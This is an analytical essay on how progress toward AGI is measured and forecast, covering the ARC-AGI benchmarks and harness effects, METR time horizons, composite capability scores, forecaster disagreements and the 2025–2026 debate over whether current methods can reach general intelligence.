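Chollet thought that no existing technique, including deep learning, could make real progress on ARC. For several years he was mostly right. A 2020 competition drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 a team reached 53.5% with a method that keeps training a network on each new task's examples. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before answering, then made rapid progress.

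This history comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. The foundation reports that even in March 2026, language models without such reasoning did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. It also claims that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to pinpoint when the new reasoning ability arrived, in late 2024. If so, the test detected an ability that years of building larger models and lowering their loss had not produced.

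A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. Its tasks take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The best AI system scored 3.0% in May 2025, and the winner of that year's competition reached 24%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0%.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) argues that broad knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems are separate abilities, because language models scored over 90% on many of the 57 subjects in MMLU but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. The two abilities were clearly separate in those models, but later models did well on both tests, so the low scores didn't reveal a lasting limit.

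A high score may also reflect practice. The foundation suspects that companies have trained their models on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles, whether deliberately or not. A model can invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers with software and train on the correct reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of numbers, reasoned that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses this colour code, but the prompt never mentioned it. The model had therefore seen ARC data, though not necessarily any of the private tasks. Chollet's formula counts such training as priors, so the same score would indicate less intelligence.

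*PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt about ARC-AGI-1. A model may produce the right grid without learning a reusable rule, so the paper tests whether the model can also apply the rule in closely related ways. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. These are all questions of construct validity that Chollet left open in 2019.

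### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few possible actions. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the system takes a, the system's score for that level is

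(h/a)²,

with a cap for systems that are much faster than people. A system that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%. One that takes 50 scores 4%, and the test stops any system that goes beyond five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck earns (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A low total can therefore mean that a system solves few levels or that it solves them wastefully.

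The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by people. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept those that at least two of them completed, so a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. The comparison with people also leaves out anyone who failed to finish the level.

At release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The score was low partly by design. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If researchers choose tasks that current systems fail, the first scores will be close to zero however capable those systems are at other tasks. The later rise is progress on those tasks, but it doesn't measure how much closer AI came to general intelligence in those six months.

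### Two scores for one model

Even before GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 scores depended heavily on the harness. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built after studying other games in the set. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without that harness. The foundation concluded that scores obtained with such harnesses mostly measure the ingenuity of the people who build them.

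OpenAI then showed that a harness could help without containing any advice about the games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history when that history grew too long. With these settings, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

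When Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it both ways. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning per move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
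|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher at the lowest effort setting than it did at maximum effort without it. The adapter also reduced the cost at maximum effort from $26,000 to about $17,000, presumably because the model did not have to work out the same things repeatedly.

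I think the 99.9% is better evidence of whether the complete system can learn these games. A person playing them remembers why she made her last move, but the standard harness removes that memory from a model unless it has written a good note, so the 62.7% partly measures note-taking. The foundation still has a reason to keep the lower figure, because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface and believes a future AGI should manage with that. The standard score is the right one for comparing models. News reports set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but those figures came from different harnesses, as TNW acknowledges of its own coverage in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

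The result also refuted the foundation's prediction that machines would need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Models now tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

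OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model saturates ARC-AGI-3, which is true when the model uses the adapter. The foundation calls this a major milestone but not AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. Most work is less orderly than the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals and do not change while the player is thinking.

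Another reason comes from Chollet's formula, which accounts for both experience and priors. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in a new game, which is a reasonable measure of experience, but it doesn't measure priors. Astra had trained on far more text and code than any person could read, and nobody knows how much of that helped. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a test of this kind should not be used for AI systems with more built-in knowledge than people have, because the comparison would be unfair. By that rule, comparing Astra with the human baseline does not establish that it is as intelligent as a person. The comparison does show that a system with Astra's training can learn an unfamiliar game very quickly, which matters more to most users.

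OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. ARC was not among the benchmarks in the launch charts that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He found that the model could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what a user wanted it to do. This is one reviewer's judgment of a different model from the one ARC Prize tested. But if he is right, it illustrates the validity problem, because ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test, among other things, the ability to work out an unstated goal.

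ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for about a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 for six months. Once the best systems score near the top, a test can no longer measure further progress, so the foundation has to keep designing new ones. It describes its goal as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, and calls that gap a moving target. Because researchers redefine the gap whenever machines close it, it can't be used to measure how far AI still has to go.

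### An AGI score out of 100

Another approach is to fix the whole list of abilities in advance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The researchers took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental abilities vary together in people, and made each worth 10 points. They divided these into narrower abilities, tested a model on each, and added up the points.

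| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, because it did not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. The total is much harder to interpret than these separate scores. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and conceded that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be severely impaired, rather like a person with amnesia.

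Other weights would give very different totals. GPT-5 earned 57 of the 90 points available for the nine abilities other than storing memories, or 63%. If storing memories counted for half of the total, its score would fall from 57 to about 32. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, so that a missing ability could not be offset by the others, both models would score zero. The theory does not determine which scoring method is right, because it describes how abilities vary among people, almost all of whom can form memories.

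Extrapolating from the total score is unreliable because storing long-term memories, one of the equally weighted abilities, did not improve at all between the two models. The total rose by 30 points in those 29 months and would reach 100 in early 2029 at the same rate, but this assumes that the memory problem will be solved by then.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, rejects totals of this kind. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, lists 23 requirements drawn from computer science, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one cannot substitute for progress on another. On that view, no single benchmark or average of several could show that a machine has general intelligence. The point about substitution is good, but the list is less secure because people are the only known example of general intelligence. With only one example, Bakshi has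 to rely on argument when trying to separate what any intelligence would need from what people merely happen to have.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures progress in units of human working time. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They then have a model attempt the tasks and fit a curve to its results. The curve can be written as

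P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The number h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024.

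A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours. To grow that much, the horizon has to double about 3.4 times.

- At 89 days per doubling, this takes about 300 days, or 10 months.
- At 196 days per doubling, it takes about 660 days, or 22 months.

METR evaluated Mythos in March 2026, so the two rates give January 2027 and January 2028 for a 50% chance of success. An 80% chance would require a horizon four times as long if k is 1, which means two more doublings, or another 6 to 13 months.

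The starting point is uncertain too. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Researchers can locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if they have enough tasks that it usually fails, and those are scarce once a model can do most of the collection. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. An error of that size would move the forecast by only one or two months, while the choice between the two doubling rates moves it by a year.

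Even a perfectly measured one-month horizon would not show that a system has general intelligence. Most adults have general intelligence but can't program, so they would fail many of METR's ten-minute tasks. Generality is about how many kinds of job a system can learn, and a horizon measures only how long a job it can manage in the areas tested. Real work also depends on knowing colleagues, customers and what went wrong last year, which is hard to include in a task that software can score. A better reason to track horizons is that a system with a one-month horizon would be economically important whether or not it was an AGI.

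### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks saturate at different times, so a researcher can't plot one score from GPT-4 to the models of late 2026. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks into a single scale. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that together best reproduce a large table of scores. On a benchmark with a D of 160 and an a of 0.1, a model with a C of 150 should score 27% and a model with a C of 167 should score 67%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models connect the tests they took.

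GPT-4 scores 125.8 on this scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. Epoch estimates that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Epoch's index does not define a score that corresponds to general intelligence. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so Epoch could add 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty and predict the same scores. It has to fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting GPT-5 at 150. Chess ratings are arbitrary in the same way, but a program's rating can be compared with the world champion's. Nobody has placed people on Epoch's scale in a comparable way. This would be difficult because a typical person would do well on ARC and very badly on research mathematics, and one number could not describe both results.

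Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* (2026) that in late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as another measure of the pace of progress. Base models have only been through pretraining, so this measure leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. Like the loss, it doesn't indicate which abilities a model has gained.

### What the forecasters are forecasting

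People who forecast AGI in 2026 gave dates decades apart, but they were often answering different questions. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, has one question about "weakly general AI" and another about the "first general AI system". The weaker system has to pass tests that include exam mathematics and an old video game. The stronger one also has to get through a long conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and assemble a model car from written instructions. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, about a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023 about every task and every occupation, including physical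 ones.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weaker set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Stronger set of tests, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
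| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 |

The expert panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on a date before 2100. The panel's median answer was an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Half of 80% is 40%, so the institute's panel results imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and an even chance only some years later.

Some of these gaps come from definitions. The Metaculus forecasts for the two questions are four years apart, and since many of the same people answer both, most of that gap must reflect the harder tests. When the institute asked two groups about the same definition, their medians were only three years apart, though individual forecasters may still have disagreed widely. The 18-year gap between the experts and the stronger Metaculus question reflects both different definitions and different beliefs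 about the pace of progress, and the published dates aren't enough to separate the two.

The AI Futures Project avoids part of the problem by forecasting more specific milestones, such as when AI could take over programming at the companies that develop it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for METR's time horizon. If someone expects the doubling time to lengthen to a year, METR's future measurements could settle the disagreement, provided it finds enough long tasks. Those measurements would not help if someone accepts the numbers but denies that the resulting system would be generally intelligent, because that disagreement is about the definition. Readers could tell the two kinds of disagreement apart if forecasters all gave a date for the same specific milestone along with their date for AGI.

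The institute found that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. This is a reason to move the panel's dates for specific abilities earlier, but a weaker reason to move its date for AGI, since benchmark scores can rise much faster than performance in every profession.

Disagreements about the pace of progress grow quickly as forecasts extend further ahead. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, estimate how fast "effective compute" is growing. They multiply better hardware (1.5 times a year), higher spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times) to get about 11, which they round down to 10 times a year. Ten years at that rate would bring a ten-billion-fold increase. At 5 times a year, the increase would be about ten-million-fold, a thousand times smaller. They also don't know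 whether a tenfold increase in computation adds a fixed amount to ability or multiplies it. They warn that with uncertainties this large, a median forecast may not be much use for making decisions.

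## The dispute over current methods, 2025–2026

The effect of using ten times as much computation depends on the method. In early 2025 the heads of leading AI companies expected AGI soon. Fortune (2025) quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought AGI could arrive as early as 2026. LeCun, still at Meta, told AFP that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models.

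### What 76% of the respondents doubted

Most respondents to a survey published that March seemed to agree with LeCun. 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey was part of a study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the society whose 1990 conference papers Cohen had examined. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote about 17 topics, and the association invited its whole community to answer questions on them (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people who did, 67% gave their main affiliation as academia and 19% as corporate research. About a fifth were students.

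Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the survey question as being about language models. The question covered all current approaches, but it asked only about scaling them up, which is narrower than the headline suggests. Someone who expected AGI from today's networks plus a better memory could fairly have answered "very unlikely".

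Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. In the reasoning group, 62% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. People who like symbolic methods may have been more likely to pick that topic, but the result suggests that many respondents doubted neural networks themselves as well as the value of scaling them.

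The panel worked from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025, when the first reasoning models had only just appeared. Live Science still described GPT-5 as a rumoured model that had never arrived, and OpenAI released it in August 2025. The survey is therefore good evidence of what a largely academic group believed before most of the progress on ARC, but a poor guide to their views now.

Both sides had interests at stake. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped organise the study, told Live Science that companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. Academics have their own reasons to hope that scaling isn't enough, since few universities can afford to train a leading model.

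Russell also made a technical argument. He said that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers. In the game of go, for example, connected stones are captured or survive together. A programmer can write a short loop that follows a group from stone to stone, however long it is. A circuit without loops can follow it only as far as its layers allow, so it has to learn many partial versions of the rule from many examples, and may fail on an unusual group. Russell pointed out that ordinary players can beat go programs that people call superhuman. His argument is weaker against a language model that reasons before it answers, because the model reads back each token it has written and can therefore repeat a step as often as the problem requires.

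According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the abilities the panel found missing included long-term planning, causal reasoning, continual learning and memory of particular events. Several well-known sceptics have built research programmes around gaps like these.

### Learning that stops at release

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues that AI models, unlike children, learn "essentially nothing" once they are in use. A toddler with a new toy may bang it about, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or imagine what it could do, and she switches between these ways of learning without being told. For an AI model, engineers choose the data, the order of training and the rewards, and if the world then changes, they have to collect new data and train the model again. A larger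 training set doesn't solve this, because rare cases never run out. Landgrebe and Smith had made a similar point about unstable data, but Dupoux, LeCun and Malik treat it as an engineering problem.

Their proposed learner has three parts:

- **System A** learns by observing, for example by predicting what will come next in a video. It can learn from huge amounts of data, but cannot choose what to look at and has trouble telling causes from correlations.
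- **System B** learns by acting and seeing what happens. It can discover new solutions, but needs a great many attempts and a clear reward.
- **System M** decides when to watch, act, plan or replay a memory. It monitors signals such as surprise and uncertainty, and sends data to the other two.

The first two parts make up for each other's weaknesses. System A can predict the results of an action, so System B has fewer actions to try. System B can turn the camera or push an object, which gives System A more useful data.

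A program, rather than people, would work out the details of System M. It would generate many learners, let each live a simulated life, and use the best to produce the next generation. Each life counts as one data point in this search, and Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions. By age two, a child awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 32 million seconds. At one observation a second, a million such childhoods would contain about 32 trillion observations, roughly twice the number of tokens in Llama 3's training text, and a computer would have to simulate every scene. The remedy may therefore also require too much computation. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with simpler environments and more efficient learners.

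They present all this as a blueprint and report no experiments of their own, though they cite game-playing programs that already combine the first two systems. They think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

Dupoux and colleagues recommend, among other tests, counting how many attempts a machine needs to learn a new video game, compared with a person. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people. Its weights were fixed, and it learned by reasoning from a record of its own moves. A deployed model can therefore learn something, at least until it loses the record. Dupoux and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They call such adaptation a minor variation on a rigid system, compared with a child who learns a whole language after birth. That fairly describes the gap in March 2026, but it makes the disagreement one of degree.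 Critics now have to specify how much a model must be able to learn after deployment and how long it must remember what it learns.

### Predicting the gist

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs. He had argued for abandoning models that write one token at a time because their errors multiply. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what will happen instead of every detail.

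Suppose a camera films a ball rolling past a tree. A model that has to predict every pixel must predict how each leaf will flutter, which is hopeless. A JEPA has an encoder E, which turns a scene into a list of numbers, and a predictor P. Training reduces the distance between the predicted summary and the real one:

‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

Here x is the video so far and y is what comes next. The leaves are unpredictable, so training tends to drop them from the summary and keep the ball. But an encoder that gives every scene the same summary makes the error zero without learning anything, so designers have to add something to prevent this.

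Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To move an object, the system receives a picture of the goal, simulates possible actions, and carries out the one that should bring the scene closest to the picture. It then looks again and repeats the process. A robot using it moved objects it had never seen, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. That is impressive with only 62 hours of robot data, but this kind of planning still works only for fairly short and specific tasks. LeCun hopes that similar models will one day plan abstract work, such as launching a product in a new market, but nobody has demonstrated this.

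The claim that language models have no model of the world is also too simple. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from the numbers inside the network, and when they altered those numbers, its predicted next moves changed to match the altered board. Predicting tokens had been enough to produce a model of a very small world. It is an open question whether it can produce a good enough model of somewhere as complex as a kitchen, and robots will probably provide the clearest evidence.

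### Copying people and learning from consequences

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models learn what a person would say, have no goal in the world, and never find out whether they were right. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Developers of language models often cite his bitter lesson to support their approach, but this outcome would be another example of that lesson, because language models depend on an enormous supply of human knowledge.

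He wants agents that keep adjusting their expectations as they act. Sutton and Andrew Barto described a way to do this in the 1980s, called temporal difference learning. If V is the agent's estimate of future reward from its present situation, r the reward it receives next, and V′ its estimate from the new situation, then the agent changes V to

V + α(r + V′ − V),

where α sets how far it moves. Suppose a go program thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, and after the next move it thinks it has a 70% chance. There is no reward until the game ends, so with α at 0.1 the first estimate rises to 52%. The program has learned something without waiting for the result.

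The best evidence for this view is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 learned go entirely by playing itself. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, even though that version had also studied human games. But go has fixed rules and a definite winner, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. Most work has none of these advantages. An agent learning to run a company might have to wait a year to find out whether a decision was good.

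David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has left Google DeepMind to work on learning from experience at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. Dupoux and colleagues cite a 2025 essay in which Silver and Sutton raise the worry that a system without interaction cannot learn anything beyond what people already know. Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at mathematics, which supports Sutton's belief in learning from experience. This improvement also suggests that starting with human text need not be a dead end.

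### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the age of scaling with AlexNet and later at OpenAI, now thinks it has ended. Transformer quotes him as saying the field is back in "the age of research again, just with big computers".

In November 2025 he told Patel that the main problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career. He thought companies train models like the first student, partly because they choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks. This would explain why a model can excel on tests and still fix one bug by bringing back another.

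Driving shows how large the difference can be. The Transformer article's writer needed 50 supervised hours before she could apply for a licence in Florida, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. The gap for language is about the same size. A child of 13 has heard about 100 million words, while Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the difference, because a teenager has been learning about roads and objects since birth, and Waymo needs its cars to be much safer than a new driver.

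Sutskever has been less open than LeCun about his remedy. He suggested that people learn efficiently partly because emotions let them sense early on whether they are doing well. But he declined to explain what his company, Safe Superintelligence, was building, so outsiders have no results to judge. He guessed that a machine able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

Investors have funded these ideas. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025, and AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in 2026. Among larger companies, Meta funded V-JEPA 2, and Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build very large models that simulate the world. But Fortune estimated that hundreds of billions of dollars were going into computing hardware for the existing approach. The alternatives have received perhaps a hundredth of that, so their lack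 of comparable results is weak evidence against them, as Hooker's hardware lottery would suggest.

### The case that current methods are enough

Defenders of current methods point to the methods' track record. Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and described the opposing view as largely a hunch that such a crude strategy couldn't produce superintelligence. Researchers have also been wrong about which failures need a new design. GPT-3's developers, for example, blamed its architecture for a failure that a larger model later overcame. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood.

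Past progress doesn't show where progress will end, so the more interesting arguments address the sceptics' diagnoses directly. In a conversation with Patel in February 2026, Amodei argued that comparing a model's training with a person's childhood is misleading, because a baby's brain is already the product of evolution. He suggested that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and a lifetime of learning. If so, the trillions of words a model trains on mostly give it a starting point that people inherit, and a fair comparison of learning speed begins after training. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games is consistent with this view.

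The size of the human genome is a good objection to the analogy. Its roughly three billion letters would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the weights of a large model can take up hundreds. The genome is too small to hold anything like the contents of a library, so it must encode a compact way to build a brain that learns well, which Sutskever and LeCun think current methods lack. Amodei can reply that a machine doesn't have to be compact. Developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, so they only have to train it once, whereas every child has to start again.

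Amodei had a similar answer to the problem of learning on the job. Some models can read a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read that much. A model can therefore read a company's manuals, recent correspondence and code before starting work, and its weights may not need to change. This answer seems right for many tasks that last days or weeks, but is less convincing for a job in which the useful knowledge comes from ten years of small mistakes, because the model would have to keep notes on them and select the relevant ones to read.

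Defenders of current methods answer Sutton by pointing to reinforcement learning. His complaint about imitation applies to pretraining, but companies now also train models on the consequences of the models' own actions. This training is limited by the supply of tasks that can be scored reliably. Tests can score code, but a legal strategy may take years to succeed, and factors other than the strategy may decide the case. Defenders expect skills learned on checkable tasks to carry over to other tasks. Mathematics training has shown that they do to some extent, but nobody can yet predict how far.

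Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that scaling a single model will not be enough, and that general intelligence will come from agentic systems, in which several agents each work on part of a task. They offer proofs, and cite the programming tools Codex and Claude Code as examples.

Their first result concerns what they call the Average Trap. Imagine a model with one adjustable number. Its error on one task is the square of the number's distance from 0, and its error on another is the square of its distance from 10. Training on both equally sets the number to 5, where each error is 25, whereas two separate models, one for each task, would each have an error of zero. Their second result is that splitting a problem into parts can reduce the error from a given amount of data. Learning a function with D independent inputs from N examples leaves an error of roughly N^(−1/D) in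 the worst case. If a system can split the problem into K parts with only d inputs each, the error is roughly K × N^(−1/d). With a million examples and 12 inputs, splitting the problem into five parts of 3 inputs each reduces the error from about 0.32 to about 0.05.

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison favours the agents. Liao and colleagues assume that the system splits the tasks perfectly and sends each one to the right specialist, without letting the single model use the same structure. A network with billions of weights can learn to recognise which task it has received and use different weights for each, and many large models have a built-in router that does this. The proofs show that dividing up a problem helps when someone already knows how to divide it, but real agents often have to work that out themselves.

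The AAAI panel that ran the survey was less pessimistic than readers might infer from the 76% figure. In its chapter on embodied AI, the panel concluded that there seemed to be no intrinsic obstacles to building robots with human-level abilities, and that researchers might already have some or even most of the building blocks.

### One name for several methods

Liao and colleagues could have answered "unlikely" to the AAAI's question and still expect systems built from today's models to reach AGI. People have used "current methods" to mean several things, and the strength of the paradigm claim depends on which one a sceptic means.

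| What counts as a current method | Who expects it to be enough |
|---|---|
| The same networks and training, with more text and computation | Very few people now |
| Pretraining plus reinforcement learning, long contexts and tools | Amodei and Altman |
| Several such models working together | Liao and colleagues |
| Any neural network trained by gradually reducing an error | LeCun, if JEPA succeeds |

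AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) took "current methods" to mean known techniques, with no "qualitatively new ideas", and acknowledged that this was not a precise definition. Models that spend an hour reasoning, run their own code and pass work to copies of themselves were standard products by 2026, but might well have seemed qualitatively new in 2019.

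LeCun doubts that language models can reach general intelligence, but JEPA, his alternative, is also a deep neural network that learns by prediction, and it is trained in much the same way. If JEPA led to general intelligence, he would have been right about language models, but someone who had doubted deep learning as a whole would have been wrong. A survey could separate these views by asking about each row of the table.

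Some disagreement would remain even if the questions were clearer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies the limits of current approaches as one of the main sources of disagreement between forecasters. It finds that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

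### Models that look for their successor

Both sides could be right. Language models might be unable to reach general intelligence but good enough at research to help find a method that can. Sceptics can use them too. LeCun's engineers, for example, could use a language model to write code for the kind of system they hope will replace it. If this led to AGI, the paradigm claim would be true of the models but misleading as a forecast, because the existing approach would have helped produce the one that succeeded.

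Companies say this process has begun. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI systems were starting to improve themselves across the industry. That month Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic chose the measure and used its own models as raters. The growth is hard to dismiss if the method stayed the same, but the 26% figure depends on what the raters counted as leading.

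OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

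Outside evidence is scarcer and less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. The study covers only two papers, and both models were older than the ones behind the September announcements. Still, it suggests that the ability to do the engineering is different from the ability to produce research that an expert accepts, and finding a new paradigm probably depends more on the second.

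A gain in engineering speed also produces a smaller gain in research speed, because researchers must still choose questions, wait for training runs and decide what the results mean. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project's time, and a model makes it ten times as fast. The project now takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

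AI research can accelerate by itself only if each improvement causes another at least as large. Suppose better models speed up research by 10%, and each further round adds half as much as the one before: 5%, then 2.5%. The total gain levels off at 20%. If each round instead adds 90% as much as the one before, the total levels off at 100%. Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that these feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Progress still depends on people supplying more money, chips and ideas, but a modest strengthening of the loops could make the total gain much larger.

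*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes a threshold for taking that possibility seriously. It argues that anyone who expects AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. The paper is itself a small example of the trend, since language models drafted most of it while researchers directed, checked and revised the work. Anthropic's 26% may be less than halfway to the threshold, because leading a piece of work under supervision may fall well short of automating it. The paper also recommends that laboratories agree on a standard way to measure how much AI research is automated, and warns that none of them may want to go first.
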